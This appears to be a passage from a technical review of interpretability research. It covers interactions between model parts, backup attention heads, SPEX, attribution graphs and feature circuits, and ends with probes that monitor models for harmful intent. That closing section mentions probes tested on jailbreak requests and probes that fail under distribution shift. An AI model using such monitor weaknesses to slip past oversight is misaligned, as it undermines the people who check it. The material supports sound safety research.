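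Testing more combinations also requires more people. A study of a million loci usually accepts a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests. For the 500 billion pairs of those loci, the equivalent standard is once in 10 trillion. Meeting it takes slightly less than twice as many people, so the number of tests matters less than the rarity of the combinations. If the interaction is half the size of a single effect, the number of people needed quadruples. Together, the rarity, the stricter standard and the smaller effect multiply the required sample by about 150. If 100,000 people were enough to detect the first variant's own effect, detecting the interaction would take about 15 million.

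Most of these limits disappear in a network, where researchers can make any combination they like. Rarity still matters because removing a feature has an effect only where the feature is active, so testing two features together requires a text that activates both. Effects also vary from text to text, so a reliable average requires many texts. But the main remaining obstacle is the number of combinations.

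### What would make a search feasible

If few interactions matter, researchers can test many at once. Removing a random half of 1,000 parts removes about 125,000 of their 500,000 pairs, and researchers can compare many such runs to work out which pairs were responsible for a change in the output. The search is also smaller if each interaction involves few parts. A thousand parts form about 8.3 trillion groups of up to five, but about 10³⁰¹ groups of all sizes.

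The search gets much shorter if the parts that interact strongly also have visible effects on their own. Researchers could then remove parts one at a time, keep the 100 with the largest effects, and test only their 4,950 pairs. The search also gets shorter if parts fall into groups that share a role. The 26 heads of the name circuit can be present or absent in about 67 million combinations, but Wang and colleagues sorted them into seven groups, which have only 128 combinations if each group is kept or removed as a whole.

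A search that starts from visible single effects fails if a backup is completely dormant. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small constructed network. A primary part supplies a signal q, which is 1 while the part is in place and 0 once it is gone. The backup's activity is a, which is also 1 or 0, and the output is

q + (1 − q)a

In the intact network, q is 1, so the output is 1 whatever the value of a. Removing the backup or slightly adjusting its activity doesn't change the output. Every measurement of the backup in the intact network matches that of a part with no function. Removing only the primary part also leaves the output at 1, because the backup then supplies the 1. The output falls to 0 only when both parts are removed.

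The DNABERT-2 pair comes close to this, since losing either row of weights did little damage. Interactions in larger groups can be missed in a similar way. In yeast, a search that built triples only from interacting pairs would have missed about a third of the three-way interactions that Kuzmin and colleagues found.

### Removing the known parts first

*Conditional co-ablation*, which Gong and colleagues introduced in July 2026, looks for backups by first removing the parts they might be backing up. On the name circuit in GPT-2 small, it works as follows:

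1. Choose the primary parts, here the three name movers. The other 141 heads are the candidates.
2. Remove each candidate alone from the intact model, and record how much the scores of all possible next words change.
3. Remove the three name movers together, and use the resulting scores as a new baseline.
4. With the name movers still gone, remove each candidate again, and record the change from the new baseline.
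5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The procedure gives a high score to a dormant backup head and a score of zero to a head that matters equally in both conditions. It takes 283 runs over the set of prompts, plus the first run of the intact model. It doesn't require the correct answer to any prompt.

The damage formula shows why so few runs are enough. With primary parts A and B and a candidate C, the increase in C's effect is

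[d(ABC) − d(AB)] − d(C) = E(A,C) + E(B,C) + E(A,B,C)

The left side needs only a few measurements and includes interactions of every order that link C to the primary parts. It doesn't show which interaction is responsible, and positive and negative interactions can cancel. Higher-order interactions seem to add little in the name circuit, where a version that measured only pairwise interactions took 567 runs and ranked the backups almost as well.

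Removing the three name movers and the eight known backups together lowered the model's lead for the right name by 1.30, compared with the 0.67 predicted by adding the effects of removing each one alone. Gong and colleagues report that the effects were approximately additive for a random set of the same size, but they give no figure. Removing only the name movers, or only the backups, did no more damage than the sum of their individual effects, so the excess comes from interactions between the two groups.

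The ranking placed a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when Gong and colleagues ranked heads by single removals. But only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight heads. Some of the rest may be wrongly labelled, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight known backups barely interact with the name movers. Gong and colleagues also tested the top eight directly by removing the name movers while holding these eight heads at their normal output, so that the heads could not respond. The lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the known backups fixed and 0.27 when they held random heads fixed.

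The method's main limitation is that someone must supply the primary parts, and Gong and colleagues treat finding them as a separate problem. A partial list can be enough, since the method ranked the backups as well with one of the three name movers as with all three. But adding four irrelevant heads to the list reduced the 94% to 74%. When Gong and colleagues supplied three wrong heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, worse than chance. A partial list would also fail if three parts could each perform the same function alone and the researcher knew of only one. The other two would stay hidden because each would compensate for the loss of the other.

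The evidence is weaker outside the name circuit. Across 12 tests with four kinds of primary heads, the rank correlation between the scores and directly measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the heads that continue repeated sequences, together with ten other heads. Choosing those ten by the method did more damage than choosing them at random, but choosing them by their individual effects did even more damage in three of the models.

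### Decoding interactions from many removals at once

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding which combinations of words in a text affect a language model's output, without starting from a known circuit. The method hides many different sets of words, runs the model on what remains, and describes the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of the group's words are hidden. For a pair of words, the size is a quarter of their interaction, averaged over every way of hiding or keeping the other words.

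Kang and colleagues assume that few terms are large and that the large ones mostly involve five words or fewer. SPEX chooses which sets of words to hide so that the terms fall into 256 bins and the runs reveal the sum of the terms in each bin. If few terms are large, most bins contain at most one of them. To identify the words in a bin's large term, SPEX repeats the runs with certain words switched between visible and hidden. A term changes sign when an odd number of its words are switched, so the sign changes reveal which words it involves.

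For example, to identify one of eight words, we can number them from 000 to 111 in binary. We switch all the words whose first digit is 1, then those whose second digit is 1, then those whose third digit is 1. If a term for a single word changes sign the first and third times but not the second, the word is 101. Three switches are enough for eight words, and ten are enough for 1,000. To identify groups of words, the switches must also give every group a different pattern of sign changes. SPEX chooses the switches using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.

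For groups of up to five among 1,000 words, about 50 switches are enough. SPEX sorts the terms into 256 bins in three ways, so it needs 3 × 256 × 50, or about 38,000, runs. That is far fewer than the 8.3 trillion possible groups, but it still takes a lot of compute for a large model. Kang and colleagues warn that the method can fail if many terms are large.

The researchers tested SPEX by hiding 10,000 new random sets of words in each text and predicting the model's output for each set. On long texts, its predictions were up to 20% better than those of methods that give each word a separate effect. They also gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people. In their version, the trolley was already heading away from the people, but the model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. A standard method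 attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing it with words like "tram" hardly helped. SPEX found an interaction among four words: both instances of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms nearly eliminated the errors.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, argues that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets and does not produce hypotheses that researchers can act on. The trolley case did produce one, but it is a single example.

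### Using simpler interactions as a guide

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming *hierarchy*, meaning that when a large interaction matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. They checked this on 20 examples from two tasks. Removing one member from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time. But they used SPEX to find the important groups, so the check covers only interactions that SPEX could detect.

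ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and fits a series of small decision trees to the results, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. With 100 words, Butler and colleagues used about 1,300 to 5,300 model runs, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. On new random sets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs 15 to 25% better than a method that treated each word's effect separately. On two of the tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of trees.

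Removing random combinations of parts can also expose the dormant backup that single removals miss. In the constructed network, the primary part is missing from half of these combinations. Removing the backup as well then lowers the score by the whole point, so the backup's average effect is 0.5. This average shrinks as the number of backups grows. If ten parts can each do the job, the average effect of any one of them is 1/512.

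The trees work less well when a part's effect reverses depending on which other parts are present. If A raises the score when B is present and lowers it by the same amount when B is absent, A's average effect is zero. Examining A first then doesn't improve the predictions of a decision tree that considers one part at a time. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly when interactions are few but lack hierarchy.

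Another weakness of ProxySPEX is that it reports the trees' interactions, which may differ from the network's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit trees but can use the same runs to estimate and correct the trees' errors. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX. The correction works best for single effects and pairs. For groups of up to k parts among n, they recommend using it only when n is below 30 or the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. With 1,000 parts, that means far more than a thousand runs for pairs, a million for triples, and a trillion for groups of five. Researchers who don't want to rely on the trees therefore need a number of runs that grows nearly as fast as the number of combinations.

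### From words to internal parts

Researchers have mostly used these methods on inputs. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) used SPEX, with up to 100,000 evaluations, to study the scores that guide an AI model in designing proteins. A relatively small set of terms described the scores well, and most of the scores' variation came from small groups of inputs.

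Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Taking three neighbouring layers (96 heads) at a time, they measured how many history questions the model answered correctly with different subsets of those heads. They then used the results to decide which heads to delete. The reduced models did better on new questions than models reduced using the heads' separate effects, and better than the best of 5,000 random choices.

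Heads acted mostly independently in the first three layers, but interactions mattered much more in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend for learned features, with larger departures from additivity in early layers, but they removed features at one position in the text and usually measured logits instead of accuracy. Analyzing three layers at a time misses interactions between distant layers, such as the one between heads in layers 5 and 8 of the name circuit.

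Removing many parts at once creates another problem, because a network missing half its heads may behave in ways that reveal little about the intact one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a study that removed 256 random sets of 32 heads, then 1,024 sets of only 8 heads to reduce this problem. But smaller sets give less information about pairs. In a model with 144 heads, a given pair would be removed together about 12 times in the first design and about 3 times in the second.

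The same study selected up to five heads for each kind of task and tested all 31 combinations of them, which is easy with a list this short. But it chose the heads by how much damage removing each one alone caused, so it would probably have missed a dormant backup head.

### Whether only a full search will do

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that only a full combinatorial or recursive search is guaranteed to control for interactions, which makes exact methods impractical for the models people now care about. This is hard to dispute without assumptions about the network, because even after a researcher has tested every combination but one, the last could still have any score.

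Approximate methods can be useful without that guarantee, because researchers can check their predictions on new combinations. If a short list of interactions explains 95% of the variation across new random combinations, the interactions missing from the list account for only 5%, however many there are. This is good evidence that countless irregular interactions don't dominate a network's behaviour, at least for the inputs and small sets of parts that researchers have tested.

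But removing a random half of the parts is a weak check for rare combinations. If ten parts back each other up, all ten are removed together in only about one in 1,000 runs. With twenty parts, this happens about once in a million runs, so a test of 10,000 random combinations would almost certainly miss it.

In the name circuit, Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal caused the largest gaps between the circuit and the full model, and they found large gaps that random removals had missed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest making searches more manageable by grouping parts with similar functions. But most of the sets Wang and colleagues found mixed heads from several groups, so a search that removed only whole groups could have missed them.

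## From lists of features to explanations of behaviour

Researchers have used feature dictionaries to explain individual outputs, such as why a language model completed one sentence with "Austin". Explaining a behaviour across many prompts has proved harder, and incompatible explanations can pass the same tests. In a model trained on gene activity, a dictionary matched known biology well but revealed very little about which genes control which.

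### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs are an ambitious attempt to get from a list of features to a pathway. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Each graph explains one output on one prompt. The method has six steps:

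1. *Replace.* Between its attention layers, a language model has multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, whose neurons process the information at each position in the text. The researchers train a dictionary called a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate these layers. Each of its features reads the model's running total at one layer and predicts part of what that MLP layer and all later ones will output. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
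2. *Correct.* On the chosen prompt, they add back whatever the features fail to reproduce, as "error nodes" with no interpretation. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model.
3. *Freeze.* They fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each head takes from each position, at their values on this prompt. They do the same with the numbers that rescale the running total.
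4. *Trace back.* Starting from the output, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output itself.
5. *Prune and group.* They keep the features and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the features and 20% of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand.
6. *Test.* They suppress or boost groups of features in the original model, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

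The correction is necessary because the features alone are a rough substitute for the MLP layers. On prompts where an 18-layer test model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence, replacing its MLP layers with 10 million features preserved its top prediction only about half the time.

Freezing makes the tracing a matter of addition. If feature s has strength aₛ, it contributes aₛwₛₜ to a later feature t, where wₛₜ is a number that stays fixed for this prompt. The total input to t is

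hₜ = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + … + aₙwₙₜ,

where the sum runs over all earlier features, input words and error nodes. To measure influence over several steps, the researchers convert the inputs of each feature into shares that add up to 1, multiply the shares along each path, and add up the paths. If one feature supplies 40% of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 30% of the output's, that path counts for 12%.

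### What freezing does to interactions

Freezing removes some interactions by holding one of the quantities involved constant. Suppose an attention head's contribution is the share of attention it gives to an earlier word, multiplied by the information it reads there. Feature A raises the share from 0.1 to 0.9, and feature B supplies 10 units of information, so with both present the head contributes 9. Removing A lowers the contribution by 8, removing B lowers it by 9, and removing both also lowers it by 9. The interaction is therefore 9 − 8 − 9 = −8. With attention frozen at 0.9, removing A has no effect and removing B still lowers the contribution by 9, so the interaction is zero. But the graph now attributes the whole contribution to B and omits A.

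This omission is serious when the interesting part of the computation is the choice of where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, and not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

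Other interactions survive freezing, because a feature is active only if its input exceeds a threshold. If reaching the threshold takes two sources, removing either one switches the feature off, just as losing either colour factor makes a sweet pea white. The contributions still add up exactly on the original prompt, but they don't predict the effect of removing one source.

Some interactions appear in the graph as their own features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, a feature that is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 promotes features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature that only adds up separate inputs from the two numbers cannot single out the pairs with a given sum. If it were active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since the same four inputs make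 up both pairs of problems. The feature for 6 and 9 represents the interaction between two digits as a single readable unit, as a separate "Starbucks" feature does for "star" and "coffee".

The addition graph also has a largely separate pathway for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the two pathways hardly interact.

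### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state. In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" promote features for saying the name of a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promote features for saying "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas directly to Austin, so the model seems to use both a two-step route and a shortcut.

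The researchers tested this by pushing groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

In a more demanding test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing a feature can spoil an answer for many reasons, but it is hard to explain why the swap produced California's capital unless the model uses a representation of the state. Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

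This comes close to what geneticists want from a locus, which is a chain of intermediate steps supported by experiments. When two active routes can each produce the answer, a graph also shows both, while removing one component at a time does not. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied.

The graphs would still omit a dormant backup, because they normally show only active features. Other inactive features can matter too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "unable to answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why an "unable to answer" feature was off. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would become active after a single ablation, which resembles using conditional co-ablation to find backup attention heads.

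The intervention tests are also fairly coarse. The researchers usually altered whole groups of features and chose the layers where the alteration had the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention patterns frozen in their tests, so the alterations could not change where attention heads attended. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. But when they compared whole patterns of change in the substitute and the original, the errors grew from layer to layer, so predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers after it.

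Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they say, they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get a clear picture of it.

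### Explaining where attention goes

Some of the same researchers soon extended the method to attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) start from the score that a head calculates for each pair of positions before deciding how to divide its attention. Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i at the position that is looking for information, and bⱼ the strength of feature j at the position it might look at. Apart from constant and error terms, the score is

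Σ aᵢbⱼmᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of features and the head's weights determine mᵢⱼ. Each term is an interaction between two features, since it disappears if either is absent. With 200 active features at each position, there would be 40,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions, but researchers can calculate them all from the weights and the activity, without any ablations. They can then inspect the largest.

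In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads seem to detect both names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from what these heads could detect at "Sally", the model suggested common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads detect a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

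The researchers had to alter 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get the effect in the Aunt Sally example. They needed to alter fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. The calculated terms explain the scores in the intact model but not how other heads will respond to an intervention.

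The extension has two other limits. A head divides its attention among all positions, so a high score at one position matters only in comparison with the rest, and the method doesn't yet automatically identify which other positions are important to that comparison. It also uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear. The extension explains attention, but its graphs lose some of the additivity that made the original ones simple.

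Attention remains an active area of work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores into contributions from interpretable features and measures how much of each score they leave unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer positions. Its graphs then needed about one-sixteenth as many pairs of positions and less than a third as many heads to account for 90% of the total influence. Some newer work, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still uses frozen attention.

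### From one prompt to many

An explanation of one prompt may not apply to another, even when the behaviour looks the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, although many features promoted that word. Some of this variation comes from feature splitting, so two graphs with different features can still describe the same mechanism.

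In other cases the mechanisms do seem to differ. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, returned to the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. For each prompt, they traced which earlier components made a head attend where it did, without using a feature dictionary. To do this, they looked for the smallest set of signals they could find whose removal would break the head's attention. The resulting circuits fell into distinct clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes of wording in the similarly sized Pythia-160M. The heads received different signals in different clusters, so the well-known name circuit is partly an average over several mechanisms.

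Franco and colleagues also used a language model to describe the signals in words, and tested whether each description picked out the right texts more often than chance. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

Researchers have begun to automate comparing graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features with less manual work. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and trains a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step is correct. Such a classifier can find regularities across thousands of graphs without anyone having to understand each one.

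Researchers could also read the connections between features directly from the weights, without using prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to understand, partly because of interference between features that are never active together. They had more success with addition, where they looked only at features active on two-digit problems.

### Sparse feature circuits and an edited classifier

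Another approach averages over examples from the start. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to study how a model matches verbs to subjects. They measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is", then estimated how much this preference would change if one feature took its value from the other prompt. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated each effect from the slope of the preference as the feature changes. They averaged the effects over all the examples and kept the features and connections with large averages, calling the result a sparse feature circuit.

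Such an average resembles the effect that a GWAS assigns to a variant. It likewise misses dormant backups, and opposite effects on different prompts can cancel. An averaged circuit can also merge separate mechanisms. Marks and colleagues found an example in the circuit for a group of texts in which the next word was "to". One feature responded to words that often come before an infinitive, and another to the objects of verbs and prepositions.

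The circuits were nevertheless small for what they explained. Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with its average activity and measured how much of the model's normal preference remained. About 100 features and error nodes preserved more than half of it in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to preserve half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because one error node can contain everything that a dictionary missed in a layer. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the test.

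Removing only a few features from the circuits eliminated the models' ability to match verbs to subjects, even with the rest of each model in place. Backups outside the circuits therefore seem to have contributed little to this task, unlike in the name task.

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to correct a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely heavily on gender. They found the features that contributed to its decisions, read the texts that activated each one, and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the profession. They removed 55 of 67 features for Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 for Gemma-2-2B. They also retrained the classifier's last step on the same biased data, with those features still removed. The table gives accuracy on a balanced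 set of biographies, where 50% for gender means that the classifier's answers predict gender no better than chance.

| Classifier | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Features removed, last step retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
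| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining, the edited classifiers did as well as classifiers trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no balanced data to make the edit. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect.

The edit depended on which features were in the circuit and what they responded to, but not on how they were connected. A list of features can therefore be enough for a useful intervention, much as a drug can work even if we don't fully understand the pathway it acts on. This was an easy case in some respects, because people can easily recognise features related to gender and the classifier had only two possible answers.

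### How many explanations fit the same network

More than one circuit in a network may reproduce the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this with networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit in it by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

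They then tried to explain each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. To see how one circuit can have many interpretations, suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.7 when only the first is 1, and 1 when both are. To interpret the neuron as a gate, one has to choose a level above which it counts as "on". It computes OR if the level is 0.2, copies the first input if the level is 0.5, and computes AND if the level is 0.8. Each choice leads to further choices for later neurons.

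Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. A match counted only if changing the algorithm's intermediate values always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total. This test is stricter than checking that a circuit gives the right answers, and similar in spirit to swapping Texas for California, but it still didn't single out one explanation.

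When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks they trained had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which gives some reason to hope that large models with many tasks are less ambiguous than their size suggests. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

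Some of this multiplicity reflects redundancy in the network rather than a conflict between explanations. If two routes can each do the job, three circuits will pass the test: each route alone and both together. With ten such routes, 1,023 circuits would pass, but only the one containing all ten describes how the network would respond to damage. Measuring interactions would reveal this redundancy, but it would not settle which logic gate a neuron computes, because that depends on how someone chooses to label the neuron's activity.

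Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that networks with a handful of neurons may be a poor guide to language models. They also note that several explanations may be acceptable if each supports the predictions and interventions that people need. But passing a test shows only that a circuit is one adequate account of the behaviour under that test. Before calling it *the* mechanism, researchers should also look for rival accounts and for an experiment that could distinguish between them. The experiments on the Dallas prompt are strong evidence against an account that uses only a memorised shortcut, but they don't distinguish between all the ways of grouping the features or assigning roles to them.

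### Feature atlases of models trained on cells

Models trained on gene activity allow a test closer to genetics, because researchers can compare the models' features with decades of laboratory findings. Geneformer and scGPT each learned from roughly 30 million cells to predict which genes are active together. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and catalogued 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

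Many of these features matched known biology. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated each feature most and checked whether they overlapped with known pathways, protein interactions or regulatory relationships more than expected by chance. They did for 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's. One such feature responded to genes involved in copying and repairing DNA.

The features also affected Geneformer's predictions for roughly the expected genes. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated features one at a time, and the median feature affected predictions for its own set of genes 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. Kendiukhov found no such difference in scGPT with the same test, but had to use placeholder values for gene activity, which probably weakened the result.

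Kendiukhov also tested a harder question, whether the features contain information about which genes control which. He gave Geneformer data from a perturbation screen of K562 leukaemia cells, in each of which experimenters had turned down one gene. Ota and colleagues used the same cell line for their map of red-cell traits. Turning down the gene significantly changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes tested. But 48 of the 100 genes encode transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes, and the features that changed matched the factor's known targets for only 3 of these. Most of the features that changed seemed to reflect a general change in the cell's state.

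The dictionary might have been the problem, since it was trained on data from a single cell line. Kendiukhov therefore trained another on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. This time 5 transcription factors passed instead of 3, but none of the original 3 was among them, so chance may explain much of both results.

The test may have missed some real knowledge. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each perturbed gene, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets. The reference database also contains only a fraction of the true regulatory relationships. Kendiukhov removed features only one at a time, so the study can't show whether combinations of features carry regulatory information that single features don't.

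Kendiukhov attributes the failure mainly to what Geneformer learned. Two genes can be active together because one controls the other, because a third gene controls both, or because both are typical of the same kind of cell. A model can predict gene activity well without distinguishing these cases. Kendiukhov suggests training such models to predict the effects of perturbations, which would give them the kind of causal evidence that Ota and colleagues used. If this diagnosis is right, the missing pathways do not result from interactions between features, and a better dictionary of Geneformer would not recover them.

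## What interactions mean for detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour

Safety researchers hope to use a model's internals to detect a known property such as harmful intent, change the model's behaviour, explain an incident, and show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Interactions between parts do little harm to detection, because a detector can work even if nobody knows how the parts combine. They are a severe problem for showing absence, because the claim must hold for every combination of parts, including those nobody has tried.

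### Detecting a known property

A probe multiplies the numbers in a layer's activity by fixed weights and adds up the results. A polygenic score does the same with a person's genetic variants. Both can fail on cases unlike those used to set their weights.

Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured this failure in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*. They set the scores' weights using 371,018 UK Biobank participants labelled white British, then estimated the scores' accuracy for 36,778 people in Los Angeles. Across 84 traits, the correlation between accuracy and a person's genetic distance from the centre of the training group averaged −0.95. Accuracy fell with distance even within ancestry groups. Among people of European ancestry, it was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. For height, estimated accuracy was 0.71 for both the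 most distant tenth of Europeans and the closest tenth of Hispanic participants. Among people who fitted none of the ancestry groups, it ranged from 0.63 down to 0.21.

Epistasis is not needed to explain this decline. Ding and colleagues' formula for accuracy assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone. Accuracy still falls with genetic distance because the training group contains little information about how distant people differ from it. As with height, differences in variant frequency and in which variants people inherit together can explain most of the loss for traits like body mass index and type 2 diabetes. According to *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020), these differences can explain 70 to 80% of the loss in people of African ancestry.

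A genetic score can even rise as the trait it predicts falls. People of African ancestry tend to have fewer neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, partly because of a variant so rare in the British training data that the score omits it. In Los Angeles, neutrophil counts fell slightly with genetic distance from the training population, while the scores rose.

Probes can fail for similar reasons. A probe may rely on something that merely accompanies the property in its training data, just as a GWAS may pick out a variant near the causal one. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this problem while preparing data on harmful requests. Only their harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting question marks.

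Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random example with the property it detects above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a model's verdict on a piece of code is right. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC fell from 0.83 on the benchmark used for training to 0.48 on another, and for Qwen3-Coder-30B it fell from 0.70 to 0.48, so both probes ended up no better than guessing. Changing the programming language lowered the AUROC less, from about 0.77 to 0.67 in both models.

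Other results are better. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of maths problems scored only 0.63 on another, but a version that describes activity relative to reference examples scored 0.75. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes a probe that detects when a model mixes up which details in its prompt belong together. In all six models tested, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference.

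Smith and colleagues trained plain probes and probes on dictionary features to recognise harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, some of which included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on different datasets with different jailbreaks. The plain probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe limited to one dictionary feature did not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new data.

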